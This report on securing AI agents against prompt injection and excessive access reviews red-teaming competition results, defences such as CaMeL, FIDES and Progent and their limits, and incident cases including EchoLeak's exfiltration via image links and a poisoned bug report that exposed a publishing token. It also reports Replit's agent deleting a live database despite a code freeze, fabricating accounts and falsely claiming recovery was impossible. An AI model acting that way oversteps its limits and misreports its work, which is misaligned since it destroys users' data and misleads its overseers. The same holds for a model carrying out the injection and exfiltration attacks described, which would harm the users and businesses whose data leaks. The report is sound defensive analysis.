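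Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explained little of this variation. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult science test, but its attack success rate was 4.8%. The researchers think that a model's training matters more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model for an agent.

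Even against Opus 4.5, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes grew at a fairly steady rate for every model, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, which was much more vulnerable, worked on Opus 4.5. If the shop switched to a cheaper model, it could therefore become vulnerable to attacks developed against a better one. The shop also couldn't judge a strong model by testing it with attacks collected from weak ones.

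All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have resisted attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Schneier quotes later figures for Claude Opus 5, which come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but they also suggest that training can make a model much harder to attack.

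Gray Swan repeated the competition several times in 2026, including as late as August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also organised a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on the agent software that companies deploy.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a defence that Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, uses fixed rules to restrict tool calls and separates deciding what to do from reading text from untrusted sources. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested uses such rules.

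Suppose an employee asks a staff version of the assistant to email the kettle customer the delivery date given in the courier's latest message. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes a process that would work like this:

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the order, fetches the courier's message, extracts the date and emails the customer.
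2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model, which can't call any tools, reads the courier's message and returns the date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy check examines these labels and allows or refuses the call.

Hostile text in the courier's message can make the second model return a false date, but it can't add a refund to a program that the planning model has already written. The labels protect against a different attack, in which the program takes the recipient's address from the courier's message. The policy check could then refuse to send private data to that address, because its label shows that it came from an untrusted source.

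According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than tool filtering or text markers, with a modest loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) later reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models and found a much larger loss. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 37.5% of tasks with its policy checks on, compared with 67–71% with them off. With the checks on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

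The checks prevented few attacks in this test because CaMeL let only five of 622 through without them. Most of the protection came from CaMeL writing its plan before it read outside text. In 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needed a tool call or a file that the plan for the legitimate task would never include. But these were AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the other 47 cases.

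The estimate of lost usefulness is uncertain because the suite has only 16 tasks and the researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own system. However, a separate group got a similar result on the Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed seven of 21 with its checks on. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, and the checks block this kind of influence. An application that rarely needs to do this should lose less usefulness.

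CaMeL also doesn't stop every attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the two models doesn't necessarily prevent an attacker from manipulating the data the plan uses. If an employee tells the agent to pay an invoice using the details on it, someone who alters the invoice can get the money. CaMeL's designers placed this kind of attack outside its scope.

Like plan-then-execute, CaMeL is poorly suited to requests from strangers. The shop could use it for employees' requests, but for customers' email, the shop's developers would have to write plans in advance for each type of case.

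### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses its next action after each result. Its code labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a second model, which has no tools, extract something from it.

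If the main model reads the untrusted text directly, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted. A policy check then refuses sensitive actions, such as bank transfers, for the rest of that conversation. FIDES can also show the main model a very limited answer, such as yes or no, because it is too short to contain an attacker's instructions. The answer may still be false, so a hostile email could make the agent choose the wrong action from two permitted ones.

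The researchers tested FIDES with one of AgentDojo's strongest fixed attacks. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded without policy checks and none with them. AgentDojo's code had counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them. One reason for rejecting such cases was that the policy had permitted the action. The zero therefore means that no attack violated the policy, though a careless policy could still permit something harmful.

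The next table shows how many tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent also stopped every attack. Hiding untrusted text helps by letting the agent do more work before the checks begin to refuse its actions. FIDES recovered much of the lost usefulness in three of the settings but reduced usefulness further in travel, where GPT-4o often misused the variables. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. Part of the lost usefulness therefore came from the model's limited skill and should shrink as models improve, while the rest comes from tasks that the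 policy is meant to forbid.

FIDES doesn't prevent attacks that corrupt text but leave the agent's actions unchanged. A malicious email could still make the second model write a false summary, which FIDES could then deliver to the right person.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is easier to add to an existing agent because it sits between the agent and its tools. A model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. For a question about order 7719, the rules might allow a lookup of that order and a reply to the customer. Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules.

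The agent may need another tool partway through its work, so Progent lets the model propose new rules. A solver, a program that compares the rules logically, determines whether the proposal would permit anything new. Progent automatically applies a proposal that only narrows the agent's access, but requires approval for one that widens it. A hostile message might lead the model to propose adding the refund tool, but the solver would still identify this as an expansion.

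Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agents' permissions to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would make far fewer decisions than someone who approves every action.

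Progent reduces usefulness only slightly, and seemingly less than CaMeL and FIDES do, but it also offers weaker protection. Progent checks the contents of a tool call, while CaMeL and FIDES also track where the contents came from. A Progent rule that allows any text in a reply to the customer would therefore allow text that an attacker had influenced.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write, and that hostile tool results may cause an update that loosens those rules. Requiring approval prevents this only if the reviewer notices what is wrong, and the approval studies give reason to doubt that reviewers will. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users can approve the wrong expansion. They also found that many of the remaining attacks in Agent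 Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

### Newer systems

Several 2026 systems try to keep CaMeL's security while completing more tasks. Randori, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus*, first tests its program on artificial data, which reveals mistakes before the agent reads anything hostile or makes a real payment. The program can also allow in advance a particular piece of untrusted data to influence a particular action, such as a payment the user has asked the agent to make using details in a file.

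With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share with policy checks on. Across three models, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both were the same case, in which the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Randori blocked this attack when the researchers removed its ability to make exceptions, but it then completed fewer legitimate tasks.

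*The LLMbda Calculus* also compares two systems that use programming-language rules to check code written by a model. TypeGuard resisted all 105 attack cases in the Slack setting, but its policies reduced completed tasks from 15 of 21 to eight. Tacit resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across AgentDojo's four settings. The exception was a scoring problem, since AgentDojo counted a verbatim quotation from a hotel review as a successful attack.

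*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with ways to verify a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL's design to groups of agents. In one of its examples, an injection in a database passes from the agent that reads the database to the agent that coordinates the work. The coordinating agent must still treat the text as untrusted, even though it came from another agent.

### Whether strong models still need strict limits

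A shop could reasonably ask why it should accept any of these losses if a good model already resists nearly every attack. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 is better evidence of resistance than a low AgentDojo score, because hundreds of people tried new attacks and could see the results. Opus 5 appears to do even better. If the only alternative were a design that left half of customers' requests unanswered, many shops would sensibly rely on the model alone.

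But a low success rate is less reassuring when one success could do great harm. At 0.5%, the 200 attempts the shop might receive in 40 days would lead to one success on average. Strangers would know less about the assistant than the participants did, so the true number might be much lower. The shop could tolerate one improper $45 refund, but not the loss of all its customer records, which the restricted lookup tool prevents.

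The large losses of usefulness in CaMeL and FIDES come mostly from jobs where an outsider's document has to influence a sensitive action. The shop can set strict limits for lookups and refunds, where it knows in advance what the assistant should do, and rely more on the model when the assistant drafts an answer about cleaning a kettle. With a better model, fewer attacks reach the policy check. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% of the time with it.

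In CAISI's experiment, a model that had been among the best in AgentDojo did badly once testers wrote attacks for it, which is another reason not to rely on the model alone. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend limits outside the model, even though they include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, companies that would have had an interest in presenting their models as sufficient.

### What the tests leave out

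Tests can't establish how hard real attackers will try. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. Most strangers would have to guess both. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, rather than an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. But participants were competing for a share of $40,000, and a criminal might put more effort into a target worth millions.

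Permissions and labels are also easier to get right in a test than in a business. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but the shop has no list of the fields attackers will use. If a developer forgot that customers can edit delivery notes and labelled them as trusted, FIDES would treat a malicious note as safe. The shop can look for such mistakes by testing a copy of the assistant with the same permissions and labels but invented customers.

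Randori resisted every attack in the 47 harder banking cases with two of its three models, but its true resistance rate with those models could still be as low as 92.4%.

Most of these tests also end after one task. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker could inject an instruction telling the agent to wait until a later request gives it the tools the attack needs. AgentDojo's first version couldn't test this because it gave the agent only one task at a time. The tests also don't follow an application for a year, during which the shop might add tools, change models and forget to remove exceptions it had approved.

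## What reported incidents show

Researchers running a controlled test decide what the agent can reach, but a business may discover what its own application could reach only after something has gone wrong. The five main cases below date from 2025 and 2026, and each has a statement from the company concerned, a vulnerability record or an investigator's report. Four of them affected customers. The fifth, EchoLeak, was a demonstration by researchers and has no known victims.

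### EchoLeak, a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the company's email and documents, and it can read whatever that employee can read. Outsiders with no access to Copilot can still send the employee an email, which Copilot may retrieve when answering an unrelated question.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on Copilot that used an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it step by step. When an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the researchers' email along with internal files. Its reply contained an image whose web address included confidential text. When the image loaded, that text reached the researchers without the employee clicking anything.

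Microsoft had three defences, and each had a gap. A classifier that looks for prompt injection missed the email because it read like a normal business request. A filter that removed links from replies didn't recognise one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. In the Claude Cowork leak, the data also left through an approved address.

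Microsoft reported no attacks on customers through EchoLeak. It scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how serious an attack could be, not whether one caused a loss. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production, but Willison's list of similar demonstrations goes back to 2023.

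Copilot did not firmly separate strangers' email from internal files, and it did not reliably limit where a reply could send data. Reddy and Gujral match these gaps to two controls in SP 800-53, least privilege (AC-6) and information flow enforcement (AC-4). One of their remedies is to label outside text so that the model does not treat it as instructions. Nasr and colleagues showed that attacks adapted to such labels can defeat them, so the labels would need to be backed by limits in code.

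Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and customers did not need to install anything. Copilot now also strips images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content.

A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data from a connected Gmail inbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. The agent's web request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers or network. A shop that logs only its own server's connections would also miss such a request. These demonstrations remain common. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four by different research teams within ten days in July 2026.

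### Cline's bug reports and its publishing token

Cline makes a coding agent that developers install on their own computers. In December 2025, the company set up another agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub, where it keeps its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run any command on the machine where it worked. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the agent had permission to read the code but not change it. However, it shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing new versions.

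A hostile bug report could make the agent plant files in the cache that would expose the release job's credentials when the job later used them. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a public library of software packages. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for.

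The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, although one computer can download a package several times. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of users' data, but whoever held the token could have published something much worse under Cline's name.

The evidence that the theft began with prompt injection is good but incomplete. Khan found signs of compromise in the release job. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, he says he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's code, so somebody else presumably took the token. Cline explains how a bug report could have exposed the token, but doesn't identify a report that did.

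Cline had limited what the agent could do on GitHub but had given it a tool that could run any command. The company now calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It says future automation will be read-only and unable to run commands. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and Cline has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a check on the identity of the release job.

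Staff must now also test whether a cancelled credential still works. When they replaced the npm token, the management page they checked showed no active tokens, but the exposed token was still valid. The shop could make the same mistake with its payment key, and a test refund with the old key would show whether it still works.

### Meta's support assistant and the wrong email address

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant to help people resolve account problems on Facebook and Instagram (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). On Instagram, the assistant could start a password reset.

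From about 17 April, attackers asked the AI application to send the reset link for someone else's Instagram account to an email address they controlled, and it did. The method worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, according to This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Instructions for the method began to spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May. Attackers briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force, Krebs on Security (2026) reported.

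Meta reported 20,225 affected people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*. The Decoder reported that the campaign lasted nearly seven weeks. That averages more than 400 accounts a day. The attackers could read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, but Meta said it didn't know what, if anything, they had looked at.

Meta said in its breach notice that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address supplied was the one on the account. Attackers exploited this software fault, so the incident combines two of the three causes of harm.

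Meta's explanation of the model's role is convincing. An honest owner who had lost access to her old mailbox might make the same request, so a model better at resisting hostile text could still have passed it on. But Meta chose to connect a public assistant to account recovery, and the check that protected the accounts had to work every time. A reset tool with no input for an email address would have avoided the problem, because code would always have sent the reset link to the address on file.

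Meta could also have found the attack sooner with an alarm for any reset link sent to an address that wasn't on the account.

Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the manipulated links and made affected users reset their passwords. Amber Hannah, a lawyer at Meta, promised in a letter to a state authority that before relaunching the tool, the company would add a step to check the email address against the account before any reset. She added that Meta was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

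### Salesloft Drift and its customers' tokens

Drift, from the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. It held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales records and support cases.

The intruder didn't need to steer a model to take these tokens. Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and copied the tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used them to export large amounts of data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts, as Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The intruder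 then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The damage to each depended on what it had connected. Elastic, a software company, found that one email account was exposed but its Salesforce data was untouched. At the internet company Cloudflare (2025), the thief studied the company's records for several days, then exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August.

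Cloudflare heard about the breach six days later. It searched the stolen text and found 104 access tokens for its own services. Customers sometimes paste these tokens into support requests. Cloudflare replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The thief had deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

A 15-minute token would have lasted long enough for that export. Narrower access would have helped more, because a chat agent on a website has little need to export every old support case. Customers could also have set their Salesforce accounts to refuse connections from unfamiliar internet addresses. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of addresses, and the thief connected from others. Cloudflare now recommends least privilege and address restrictions for all such connections.

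Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and revoked those too. Salesloft took the whole product offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September with new credentials, shorter sessions for internal systems, better logs and narrower privileges. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft's early statements didn't explain how the intruder had got into GitHub or why the tokens were in that cloud environment.

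The shop would be in the same position as Drift's customers if its help-desk company held a token for the customer database. Anyone who stole that token from the company could expose all 200,000 records, however well the shop guarded its own keys.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, used Replit in a 12-day experiment. Replit's agent writes and runs software to a user's instructions. It could change both Lemkin's code and his live production database, which held real records.

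The agent deleted the database without any attacker's involvement, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told it to leave the live system alone. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and that the agent also generated about 4,000 fake user accounts.

The agent's output then stated that recovery was impossible. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data. Anyone who has a similar accident should therefore check the backups directly instead of asking the agent whether the data can be recovered.

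The code freeze existed only as text in the model's input, so nothing enforced it. The database would have rejected the command if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can't touch live code. NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem.

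Other reports of overreach are less detailed. Tangermann mentions an in-house agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data to people who weren't authorised to see it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a file, read far more of the computer's settings than it needed and leaked live passwords.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Telling a model that it has no access doesn't block the connection, so the shop should confirm that its test copy of the assistant can't reach the real payment service.

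### What case reports leave out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. Meta's figure counts the people affected, but not the resets the assistant handled correctly. The reports also don't cover companies that gave an agent equally careless access and had no trouble.

Many failures never become public. The Meta figure is available because Maine publishes breach notices, and the Replit case is known because Lemkin was posting about his experiment as it happened. A shop that lost $180 on four toasters would probably not report it. Some organisations don't know they have anything to report. Elastic received no notice that the Drift theft had affected it, and found the exposed email account only because it looked. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained one of the four incidents.

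Attacks that controls stop are even less visible. When a policy check refuses a hostile request, there is no loss and nobody writes a post-mortem. Incident collections therefore consist almost entirely of attacks that succeeded, which makes it easy to misjudge how much a missing control contributed. If nine in ten companies kept long-lived keys, about nine in ten victims would have them too, even if the keys did not raise the risk of a breach.

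Published records can also be wrong. The OECD entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, but Lemkin's own account contradicts this. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

### Which controls would have helped

Case reports are more useful for tracing how a failure happened. Once an investigator has established the steps, a reader can judge which control would have interrupted them. The table gives these judgements, not test results. "Prevented" means the control would probably have stopped the main harm, "limited" means it would have reduced the harm, and "revealed" means it would only have brought the problem to someone's attention. A dash means little or no effect.

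The table omits filters and written instructions because they failed in two of the cases. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email, and Replit's agent deleted the database despite the code freeze.

Revoking the stolen token would have prevented the Cline release, because the thief used it eight days after staff thought they had revoked it. In the Drift breach, revocation could only limit the harm, because the thief had already copied data by the time anyone revoked the tokens. Tying the tokens to Drift's own servers would have blocked the thief's connections, but an intruder inside those servers might have been able to connect from there. The separation between Drift and Salesloft's main application did limit the breach, as Mandiant found little more than reconnaissance in the main application.

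| Control | EchoLeak | Cline | Meta | Drift | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower tools and permissions | Limited | Prevented | Prevented | Limited | Prevented |
| Code that fixes where data or links can go | Prevented | — | Prevented | — | — |
| Separation of untrusted work from sensitive or live systems | Prevented | Prevented | — | Limited | Prevented |
| Short-lived credentials tied to their holder | — | Limited | — | Limited | — |
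| Tested revocation or recovery | — | Prevented | — | Limited | Limited |
| Logs and alarms | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |

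## What scans and surveys of deployed systems show

Researchers can directly measure how common careless access is by scanning the internet for exposed servers, examining published tools and searching public code for keys. Incident reports can't show how common it is. Security companies more often survey managers about what their organisations do, which is easier but much less reliable.

### Exposed servers

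*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 28,715 possible MCP servers through two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied as live servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

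The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one server, which its owner meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. They couldn't test another 316 because of strict corporate access controls, so the result probably overstates how common flaws are among OAuth servers in general.

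In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers and tested 414. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, though a server without OAuth may still require a key. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers that needed no credential at all, there were 106 out of 464.

| Scan | No OAuth | No credential needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 69.6% of 7,973 | 40.6% of 7,973 |
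| Padilla | 91.8% of 414 | 22.8% of 464 |

Whether Padilla's servers look better or worse depends on which of the two definitions is used. The 91.8% is probably too high for MCP servers as a whole, because Padilla didn't test servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error. However, some of the fixed tokens Padilla found were predictable or empty, so they gave no real protection.

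Of the 464 servers, 193 had disappeared three days later. Many were probably experiments that developers had switched off. Only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated most dangerous had disappeared.

Counts of other exposed software vary even more. In May 2025, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reported 320,102 public LLM services across 15 software frameworks and found that unauthenticated access to critical operations was widespread. For the agent OpenClaw, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites scans that found over 900 gateways without authentication. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks in late March 2026 that found about 500,000 internet-facing instances, of which more than 15,000 (about 3%) were directly exploitable. The two OpenClaw totals differ more than 500-fold because the scans ran at different times and counted different things.

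None of these scans covers servers on private networks or on users' own machines, which Padilla thinks may be most MCP servers. If the shop kept its order server on a private network, a scan would miss the server and any excessive permissions on its database account.

### Permissions of published skills

Agent skills are packages of instructions and scripts that developers share so an agent can do a particular task. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 of them in May 2026 and confirmed that 6,590 (9.6%) did more, or collected more data, than their task required. The excess came mainly from the plain-language instructions, so a tool that checked only the scripts would miss much of it.

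*SkillGuard* (2026) studied a smaller set of 1,260 skills and classed 53% of the permissions they needed as "dangerous". A dangerous permission isn't necessarily excessive. The shop's refund tool, for example, needs one to pay out money.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) counted 94 skills that requested far more access than their stated purpose required, and 52 that reached stored credentials. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), citing what appears to be the same study, gives the sample as 1,218 skills.

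*Beyond Maliciousness* also explains why a skill's list of permissions is a poor guide to its access. Earlier studies of phone apps mostly found apps that requested more permissions than they used, but the phone blocked anything an app hadn't requested. The permission field in an agent skill restricts nothing, so the skill can reach far more than it lists. A study that relied on these lists could badly underestimate what skills can access. A developer at the shop who installed a skill would need a sandbox or policy check to enforce any limit.

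### Secrets in public code

GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, found 23.8 million of them in public GitHub commits (saved code changes) made during 2024, 25% more than the year before. It found at least one secret in 4.61% of 69.6 million public repositories. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites these figures but separates vendor counts from academic evidence. It also cites an academic study that found many leaked secrets still worked long after developers had published them.

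GitGuardian's total covers every kind of secret. For AI, *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that leaked OpenAI keys had increased 1,212-fold, to an average of 46,000 a month. The increase is probably so large because there were very few such keys to leak at the start. The harm from a leak also depends on what the key can reach.

Detectors may miss some leaks from agents. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a skill can contain a credential in its plain-language instructions or print one into the text the model reads, and that existing detectors don't cover either case.

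### What organisations say about their agents

Surveys can cover internal systems that scans miss. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access.

Shared credentials also appear to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 43% of respondents relied on shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents run as human users. Aembit, which sells identity management for software, commissioned the survey.

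The security company Cequence and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates published a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to SecurityBrief UK. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33% said they enforced least privilege. The rest gave agents broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

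Few organisations seem able to reconstruct what an agent did. *Unexpected AI Agent Activity Reported by Nearly Half of Organizations* (Campus Technology, 2026) describes a Salt Security survey of more than 380 professionals, in which only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's complete activity and 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly.

Okta, Aembit, Cequence and Salt all sell products for the problems their surveys found. A sponsor can choose the questions, the respondents and the results it publicises, though that doesn't make the answers false. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that more than 300 security professionals most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had and least often with products made specifically for AI, a result less useful for selling such products.

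### What counts as an incident

Headline figures for AI incidents range from about half of organisations to nearly all. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, gives the highest figure, and Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports another result from the Cequence survey. The figures can't be ranked or averaged because their definitions differ too much. For example, the survey described in IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* counted employees' use of unapproved AI tools as an incident.

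| Company behind the survey | Respondents | What counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs | Insider risk from AI agents | 95% | Pogorelec |
| Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | An agent acting beyond its intended scope | 65% | Mascellino |
| Check Point | 1,042 IT and security professionals | Unapproved AI use, attacks using AI-generated content, or data leaks through AI services | 54% | IT Brew |
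| Salt Security | More than 380 security and technology professionals | A confirmed or suspected unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action by an agent | 49.8% | Campus Technology |

In a survey from September 2026, Censuswide asked 501 US IT and security leaders at companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees about their AI agents. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, paid for the survey. The definition of an incident matters considerably even within this one set of answers. IRONSCALES's chief executive told Hinton (2026), in *AI Agents Are Getting Phished*, that an AI tool merely summarising a phishing email would count as an incident.

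| Definition of an incident | Share of the 501 |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content, confirmed or suspected | 77% |
| The same, confirmed cases only | 57% |
| An AI tool exposed sensitive information, confirmed or suspected | About 25% |
| The company lost money | No data |

Under the broadest definition, the support assistant summarising a scam email for an employee would count as an incident, even if nobody lost anything. If the 501 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 77% would be about four percentage points. Changing the definition would change the figure by far more than that, and a larger survey that asked the same question would have the same problem.

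Survey results also depend on which companies are surveyed. In the IRONSCALES survey, 96% of respondents said their company used AI agents or similar tools. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used any AI technology, as did 49% of those with 250 or more. The countries and questions differ, but the IRONSCALES figures are clearly not a reliable estimate of a small business's own risk.

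DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is better evidence about ordinary businesses, because it is government-funded and uses a representative sample of UK organisations. It covers all cyber security, not just AI. In the previous 12 months, 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack, 19% had been victims of a cyber crime, and 3% had been victims of a cyber crime other than phishing. The share identifying a breach or attack was 42% among the smallest businesses and 69% among large ones, so a survey of large companies alone would give a much higher figure. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0.

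Surveys can also miss incidents. In Check Point's survey, 24% of respondents lacked the visibility to say whether they had experienced one. The true rate of harm from AI agents could therefore be higher or lower than the surveys suggest.

### Where measurements and answers agree

Scans and surveys agree most closely on long-lived credentials. Of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' scan that required authentication, 49% used a fixed token or key. In a survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders by Teleport (2026), which sells identity software, 67% of organisations relied on static credentials for AI systems. Although the first figure is a share of servers and the second a share of organisations, both suggest that designs like the shop's single payment key are common.

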